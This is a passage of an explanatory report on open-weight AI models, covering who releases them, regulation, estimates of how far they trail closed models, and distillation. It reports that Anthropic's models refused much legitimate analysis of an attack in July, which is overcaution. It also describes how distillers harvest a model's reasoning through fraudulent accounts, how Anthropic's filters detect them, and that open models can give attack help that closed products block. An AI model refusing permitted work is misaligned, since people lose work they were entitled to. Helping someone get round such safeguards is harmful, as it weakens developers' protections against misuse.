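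### Rules that reward openness

Regulators can also change the incentives directly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the developer makes money from them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer responds when the regulator sets a minimum degree of openness, *τ*, and a penalty for every model below it.

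The developer supplies a general model with performance *α*₀, and a specialist improves it for a particular use, to performance *α*₁. If the model is closed, the two companies share the revenue, and the developer receives a fraction *δ*. As the developer opens the model, it loses this income but gains in reputation, by a fraction *ε* of performance, and saves hosting costs, a fraction *c*. It also has to prepare the release, and this costs more for a more capable model. The developer opens its model to the required degree only if the penalty is greater than

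*τ*[(*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁ + *α*₀]

Suppose the required openness is 0.5, the developer receives 90 per cent of the revenue, and reputation is worth 15 per cent and hosting 1 per cent. If the specialist adds little, it takes a penalty of 0.87 to make the developer open a model with a performance of 1, and a penalty of 4.35 for a model with a performance of 5. A fixed penalty therefore has less effect as models improve.

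If the penalty is too small for the openness the rule requires, the developer pays it and stays closed, and nobody benefits from the rule. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer may withdraw its model. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist puts in more work and there is more revenue to share. For strong models, the rule can still encourage the specialist to work more, but only by leaving the developer worse off.

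Without regulation, the developer tends to make weak models partly open and keep strong ones closed. This gives premise 3 some support, since the premise is only about strong models. However, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes no competition between general developers. A developer with a strong model can expect plenty of paying customers if it has no rivals, but if one or two rivals have better models, it might have few customers and would lose much less by giving its model away.

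For the same reason, an exemption is most useful for developers who are close to opening their models anyway. In the three-developer race, C would open its model without an exemption. A and B would each need one worth more than half a point of progress.

### Who is left to defend premise 3?

A developer gains by publishing its weights when

own progress + extra profit from complements > progress of its best rival + lost sales + cost of the release

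with everything measured in the same units. Nothing in game theory makes the left-hand side smaller for every developer. Someone who wants to defend premise 3 would have to estimate these quantities for each company and government able to train a strong model, and find that none of them gains. Critics, in turn, have to show that at least one developer's gains are real, which neither illustrative numbers nor Jamison and Yu's estimate can do.

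The narrower premise that nobody gains by giving away a frontier model is easier to defend. Habibi's theory predicts that developers are less likely to open a model the further they are ahead of their rivals, and he finds this in his data. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes companies converging on the same pattern, keeping their frontier models closed and releasing open models that are behind the frontier.

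If that pattern holds, followers' incentives help determine how far open models trail. Suppose C improves until its next release would give A 1.2 points. C then stops publishing, but another developer can take over its old position and its reason to publish. The best open model would keep improving, but it would trail the leader by about the distance at which a release starts to help the leader more than the developer who makes it. This distance could be large even if several followers were capable of getting much closer.

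A developer with a valuable complement is an exception, because it may gain from a release even when the release helps the leader. Habibi also finds that large technology companies are more likely than others to open their models, as we would expect if complements matter, since these companies have the most other products to sell.

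## Who releases open models now, and what could make them stop?

Premise 3 of the case for a dominant developer fails if even one developer gains by giving away a strong model, and by late 2026 several were giving them away. In October, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (individual weights), and the French company Mistral released one with a trillion. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had already published one with at least two trillion. But models become outdated quickly, so open releases can keep a leader from dominating only if someone keeps funding new ones.

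### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open models. The best-known of these companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Alibaba and Xiaomi. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese developers, as close followers of the American leaders, have won trust by publishing their weights, and that they gave up revenue in exchange for users around the world and a recognised brand.

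A young company can also release its weights to show that its model is its own work. If it offers only a website, investors may suspect it of reselling another company's model, whereas anyone can download and test released weights. This motive weakens once the company is well known. Alibaba has a more ordinary reason to release its Qwen models, since it charges for hosting them. Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and presumably wants a good model for its own products whether or not it releases the weights.

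Some commentators think China's government also has a strategy behind the releases. Free models lower the profits investors can expect from American AI companies, which may reduce how much those companies can raise. Cheap AI everywhere could also favour the country with the most factories, if AI and industry are complements. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives a milder official account, saying that China has long encouraged open-source development and wants to help developing countries strengthen their AI. The releases are consistent with both accounts and with ordinary commercial interest. Only a release that the government had requested and that lost its developer money would point clearly to a national strategy.

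Mistral says it releases open models to give organisations "the power to own, customize, and control their AI", which it calls sovereign AI. A ministry that worries about losing access to an American service can run Mistral Large 4 on its own machines, and Mistral sells hosting and computing power to customers who would rather not run it themselves. The company promised the weights when it previewed the model in early October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company published them on 29 October, after three more weeks of training.

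Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta also seems to be seeking customers who want an open model but not a Chinese one, judging by the title of its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

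Nvidia sells chips used to run AI models, so it gains when more people run them. It published a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the model cheaper to run on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has not said it did this to sell chips, but its business suggests that motive.

OpenAI also has an open model series, gpt-oss. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing open source as part of "democratizing access." But Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that gpt-oss and Google's open Gemma models generally rank behind the Chinese open models. Both companies can afford to give away models that are too weak to take many customers from the ones they sell.

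### Who pays for the next model?

Sceptics argue that none of these motives brings in enough money. Fast Company's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argued in July that frontier models cost so much to develop that closed weights were becoming inevitable. Investors in AI laboratories want customers to depend on a few providers that charge a premium, and a free product would deprive them of that premium.

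Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open developers can earn money by selling hosting, adapting models for particular customers and building agents that carry out tasks inside a business. It concedes that these developers have attracted far less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic, but cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of highly profitable products.

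Android is a better precedent for open models than Linux. Volunteers and many companies can improve Linux a little at a time, but a new generation of AI model usually needs another expensive training run. Google could pay for Android because it earned money from searches and apps on Android phones. An open model similarly needs a sponsor with something else to sell.

Selling hosting may not bring in enough to cover the cost of training an open model. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and its developer keeps 20 cents of every dollar customers pay it for hosting. The developer must sell $1.5 billion of hosting to recover the cost. If other hosts, which paid nothing for the training, get two thirds of the business, customers must spend $4.5 billion in total on hosting for this model before a better one replaces it. Alderson writes that dozens of companies host open models, generally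 at less than a tenth of the price of frontier models, so the developer can't easily raise its own price.

Some developers have responded by tightening their licences. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2.6 model requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. That brings Moonshot recognition but no payment. DeepSeek has instead made its terms more permissive.

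A follower's costs are also lower than the leader's, though they rise as fast. By the estimates given earlier, the computing power used for frontier training grows about fourfold a year, and the amount needed for a given quality halves every eight months. A follower that stays exactly one year behind therefore needs only about 9 per cent of the computing power the leader is using at the time. If the leader spends $1 billion on training, the follower spends roughly $90 million. Two years later, at the same price for computing power, the leader would spend $16 billion and the follower $1.4 billion.

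Few organisations could spend that much on something they give away. Meta could pay from its advertising revenue and Alibaba from its retail and cloud businesses, but a start-up would need very patient investors or government funding. Alderson suggests that the Chinese state may already be subsidising the country's developers, perhaps heavily.

Open models have so few sponsors that individual decisions can affect the supply. Meta moved away from open models and partly returned to them within a year. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to promote a public letter supporting open weights, and he resigned as chief executive in November.

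### When a follower closes its best model

Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, then kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed. In August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, less than three months after Fast Company wrote that the Muse Spark models were unlikely to become open any time soon.

But Meta hasn't gone back to releasing its best models openly. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reports that the open release came days after Meta announced its newest closed model, which Meta says rivals the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta can charge for the new model while using the older one to attract developers and hold down its competitors' prices.

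Alibaba may be moving the same way. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Alderson had already noticed that Alibaba was offering some models first, or only, as a paid service.

Commercial interest could explain this, but so could caution. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the ability of recent models to help with cyberattacks, after China's government proposed banning exports of such technology. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights in August. A developer worried about misuse can therefore weaken or delay an open model instead of cancelling it, although a weakened model competes less well with closed ones.

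The pattern at Meta and Alibaba fits Habibi's finding that developers are less likely to open a model the further ahead they are. By the same logic, Moonshot would have good reason to stop publishing its best model if it overtook the American companies.

However, the company it overtook would become a follower, so there would still be followers after the lead changed hands. But a former leader usually has paying customers to protect. A company that loses first place but keeps $20 billion in sales has much less reason to publish its models than a start-up with few customers. The supply of open models would fall most if the challengers with the least revenue all became successful sellers.

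### The July letter and its critics

Governments could also stop the supply of open models, and in 2026 companies argued publicly over whether they should. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models before the July letter. OpenAI said it supported openness within a national framework, but it had not explained what that framework would be.

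Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July 2026 with the backing of Nvidia, Meta and other companies. The companies argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can use open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers can avoid depending on a single supplier, and that competition spreads the gains from AI more widely. They ask the US government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

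On safety, the letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it says that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure.

Brookings reports, for example, that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face made progress with the compressed version of GLM-5.2 instead.

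OpenAI and Google signed the letter within a day, and the published list has more than 200 organisations. Anthropic did not sign. The letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model, so the breadth of the list is weaker evidence of future supply than it looks. OpenAI can still sell its best models only as a service. The letter also leaves room for legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which suits companies that accuse others of distilling their models without permission.

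Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied three days later. According to Fast Company, he wrote that Anthropic had never sought to ban open-weight models. He wanted the United States to keep its most powerful chips out of places such as China and to punish foreign developers for large-scale training on the outputs of Western models.

Amodei's best argument is that the developer of an open model can't cut off a dangerous user or fix the safeguards in copies other people have. His two proposals are also narrower than a ban, since an American company that trained its own model on its own data could still publish the weights.

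Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser on AI to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. Safety rules that only a closed developer can meet would remove its cheapest competitors. Amodei's proposals would mainly slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, and those companies also compete with Anthropic for customers. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on independently built models.

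The charge is plausible, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong, since a rule can benefit its supporters and also reduce a real danger. Many of the letter's signatories also have an interest in the outcome, because they sell chips, cloud services or software whose value rises when models are free. A fairer test of a proposed rule would be whether it sets the same limit on risk for open and closed developers and lets each meet it in its own way. Open developers would find the limit hard to meet if it required them to be able to recall a model.

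### What the law restricts

Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that by mid-October the United States had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. On 20 October, however, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order also covers tools that other companies have built on DeepSeek's open code, and requires government suppliers to keep DeepSeek out of their own systems. The law firm Steptoe, in its newsletter *Sanctions Update* (2026), expects this to discourage suppliers from using DeepSeek's models for any purpose.

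China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order shrinks DeepSeek's market but leaves its weights available for download.

A second American measure affects whether Chinese developers can train new models at all. Since 2022, export controls have made it hard for them to buy the best chips, so some rented computing power abroad. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that companies in South-East Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them out. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, chip suppliers need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's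 remote access to advanced SI chips*. Some data centres already serving such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times version of the report, adds that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source partly blamed American companies' improving defences against distillation and said the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

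A longer interval between releases makes the best open model older, even if each new one is as close to the frontier as before. Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average if the company releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. The rule would therefore add about three months to the company's average lag, and up to six just before a release.

US curbs on overseas computing would hurt some Chinese developers less than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply enough chips for training. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether their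 hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the curbs will have led Chinese developers to a chip supply that Washington can't cut off.

China has proposed its own export controls. The draft of 16 October would require a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk found that four released Chinese models had reached the parameter threshold by 20 October. None had reached the training threshold, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.

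The draft could still allow developers to release open models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry says automatic authorisation may be available for open-sourcing, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Global Times describes this as approval as soon as a developer files. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases.

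Even so, a developer would need the government's approval for each new release above the thresholds, and the government could make approval harder without changing the law. The ranking threshold applies to the models that matter most for competition with the leader. The draft also lets companies sell foreigners online access to a restricted model without a licence, so it favours selling access to a strong model over publishing it. In the short run, the draft may instead lead to more open releases because, as ChinaTalk points out, developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

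The European Union has no comparable ban. But the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so the exemption may do little for the strongest models.

### Could every supplier stop at once?

A restriction in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to publish open models, and may encourage them to. If the Chinese government stopped approving releases, companies that wanted an open model would turn to Meta or Mistral, which could expect to sell more hosting and other services. If the US government banned American companies from releasing open models, the Chinese and French models would face less competition.

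People who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it, but they would need a new supplier to keep up with the frontier.

Having several suppliers helps only to the extent that they don't all stop for the same reason. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of giving up on strong open models within a few years. We can compare a case where their decisions are independent with one where there is also a 20 per cent chance of an event that makes them all stop.

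| Suppliers | Chance that all stop, if independent | Chance that all stop, with a possible common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.5% |

If five suppliers decide independently whether to keep releasing open models, it is very unlikely that all of them will stop. But if there is a 20 per cent chance of something happening that would make them all stop, the chance of a complete stop is at least 20 per cent, however many suppliers there are. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a long list of open developers is less reassuring than it seems.

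Rising training costs could lead several sponsors to stop releasing open models together, because they affect every sponsor at about the same time. Alderson also imagines governments merging developers, as China did with its railway manufacturers. A state-backed laboratory that replaced five competing companies would have less need to win users by giving its model away, and a single decision could end its open releases.

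A disaster traced to an open model might have a similar effect if it led governments to restrict releases together. The United States and China already have a channel for talks on AI, and an agreement between them could cover Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia as well as the Chinese developers. It would not cover Mistral, but Mistral's Large 4 runs on Nvidia chips, so the United States would have some influence over Mistral too.

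## How far behind are open models, and could a secretive leader leave them behind?

Premise 5 of the case for a dominant developer is that open models might come too late or be too weak to matter, even if several developers keep releasing them. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models between two and eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because evaluators test different skills and convert scores into months differently.

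### Turning scores into months

To measure a lag, an evaluator gives open and closed models the same tests, notes the open model's score, and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as

*D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the date on which a closed model first reached its score.

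*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this rule to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had been released. A lag averaged over time is therefore longer than the lag on release day.

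The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, combines many tests with a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *δ*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old at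 the time of the evaluation.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, based on its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

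The choice of rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so under the looser rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a later model.

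Another comparison also suggests that open models are more than four months behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points and likens it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### What evaluators found

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cyberattack abilities of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those of older closed models. The evaluation included 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in security. It also included simulated company networks, such as "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

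On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model at the time.

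Epoch AI has also measured the lag on individual skills. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, for GLM-5.3, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Who measured | Period | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many skills | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many skills | 4 months on average (6 under the strict rule) |
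| CAISI | April 2026 | Many skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Many skills, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's combined score and shrank on AISI's cyber tests. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. That range would also cover most of the estimates made since.

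Estimates for a single model differ almost as much. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open model at the time.

| Source of the comparison | Test | Closest closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
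| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Many skills | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

A developer can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or by training on similar problems, and can choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones, put the lag at eight months.

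Of CAISI's two software tests, the private one showed a much wider gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42 and 78. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a larger set of public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

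Tuning may not explain all of this. The post points out that people who run private tests often use outside hosts, which may serve open models badly and make them look worse than they are. That can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. But PortBench could also be harder, and hard tests leave more room for a gap. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but it is hard to judge from those scores how far apart the models are on problems neither can reliably solve.

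For the same reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years. A test that suits 2026 models is too hard for 2023 models, which all score near the bottom, so their ranking is largely noise. The same happens when 2026 models all score near the top of a test from 2023.

Narrow tests can also misrepresent a model's overall ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 did so in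 none. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The institutes call these results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from the Chrome test alone. In other fields, open models can match or beat closed ones. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

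Comparing models at equal cost could also make the lag shorter. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with in each run on the simulated network. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could buy 71 runs with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97 per cent of the time. Extra runs only help if the model has some chance of succeeding, and the open models tended to get stuck at the same steps. But the lag would be shorter on tasks where a user can cheaply check the results and keep the best.

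The cyber comparisons also count capabilities that the public can't fully use in closed models. CAISI tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, whereas the versions on sale block many requests for help with attacks. Someone who wants that help might get more of it from an open model six months behind than from the leader's product.

### What the public frontier leaves out

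All these estimates compare open models with models that evaluators have been able to test, most of which are sold publicly. As explained earlier, the leading developers have better models that they have not released. If the best open model is four months behind the public frontier and the leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the open model is seven months behind the internal model.

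Mythos Preview shows roughly how large the correction could be. Anthropic announced it nine weeks before Fable 5, the company's first public model of that class. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, reached Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind rather than six.

Followers also have unreleased models. Moonshot must have finished Kimi K3.1 Pro some time before it published the weights, and a company such as Alibaba may keep its strongest model closed. A lag measured from published weights therefore overstates how far behind the followers' research is. It is still the right measure for a customer or government that wants a model nobody can take away.

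### The gap that should have closed on 3 December

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, which helps businesses run open models, measured how far open models lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fits a straight line to the data and extends it to the date in the title, when the lag would reach zero.

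He didn't take the result seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and averaged the lags, the average stayed almost flat over time at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, which reduced the lag on the headline index. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

The gap was still there on 3 December. Raschka's 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from that day but uses a different index. On the index Dborin had used, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Artificial Analysis had by then rebuilt that index so that developers can't train on most of the test. The forecast therefore can't be checked exactly, but an 18-point gap is too large for the change of test to alter the conclusion.

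A line fitted to a few lags also depends heavily on where it starts. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. A straight line through these two points reaches zero in mid-2028. If the line starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind in July 2024, it reaches zero in 2047.

The lag may also stop shrinking before it reaches zero because, as explained earlier, followers have less reason to publish their weights as they approach the leader.

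### How followers keep up

Followers get some of their methods free from published research. They also learn from each other's open models, which they can study in detail or build on. Staff who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed.

Followers can also rediscover a secret method, since developers use similar chips and know the same literature. Suppose each of five followers has a 20 per cent chance of finding the leader's method within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 67 per cent, and if any follower that finds it publishes it, all five have it.

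Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued that this lets more organisations afford any given level of capability, but also lets the organisation with the most computing power go further than anyone has before. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, the rate given earlier, the leader and a developer with a tenth of its chips would each get 2.8 times as much out of their chips after a year. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, still appear first at the company that spends the most, and then spread.

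How quickly capabilities spread to followers depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is hard to estimate. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's computing power and never gets more would need 40 months to match the leader's current model if efficiency doubles each year. It would need 12 months if efficiency rises tenfold each year, and 8 months if it rises thirtyfold.

Epoch AI's estimates of training computation show why researchers have trouble choosing between such rates. Twenty-one months after the original GPT-4, DeepSeek's V3 scored higher with about a sixth of the computation, which suggests that efficiency roughly tripled each year. But only three months after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an update of DeepSeek's R1 matched it with an eighth of the computation. Efficiency across the industry can't have risen eightfold in three months. DeepSeek was probably already more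 efficient than Anthropic, or had learned from other companies' models, and comparing two models can't separate these explanations from general progress.

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of the computation, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the usual rate, training efficiency takes years to improve tenfold, so Moonshot must have had other help or unusually good methods of its own.

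Theft is the fastest way to catch up. A follower that steals the leader's weights can use the leader's model at once if it has the chips to run it, but it may not know how to build the next one.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation is the most disputed of these channels. A follower sends a stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

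According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, the most valuable data for distillers. The reasoning gives the follower's model more to imitate than a final answer does, because it includes the steps that led to the answer and the mistakes corrected on the way.

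Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of copying its Claude models in this way. It said the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on users in certain countries. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have looked unusual.

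The accusations continued through the year. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, an October Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Anthropic accused Zhipu of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and that Zhipu did not immediately respond. The United States has also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's abilities into Kimi K3, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

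Anthropic made the accusation, supplied the evidence and competes with the companies it accuses. Its account is specific, and it can see its own traffic, so the exchanges probably took place. But it can't see how the other companies used the text. They might have trained on most of it, or used some of it to test their own models against Claude.

The amount of text also suggests that distillation supplements a follower's own training rather than replacing it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word), the total across the three companies would be 32 billion, while developers train large models on trillions. A follower therefore still needs to build a strong model of its own before the leader's answers can improve it much.

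### How much do followers depend on it?

Anthropic has tried to cut off this supply. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new defences had reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

KultureGeek describes these defences. Anthropic restricts how customers can move Claude's reasoning between accounts or feed it to older, less protected models. Its filters screen for requests meant to extract the reasoning, and it compares accounts for signs that the same operator runs them, such as similar wording and payment details. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting. It also charges for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

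Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also says its filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, which would still affect many people on a service of that size. As KultureGeek notes, nobody has audited these results, and Anthropic measures only its own platform. A distiller could turn to other companies' models.

If followers depended heavily on Claude's reasoning, their next models should fall further behind, and there are some signs of this. As the previous section described, Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one source partly blamed the new defences. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, from three to six, but it attributes this to the loss of rented chips as well as the defences, and doesn't explain how it arrived at nine.

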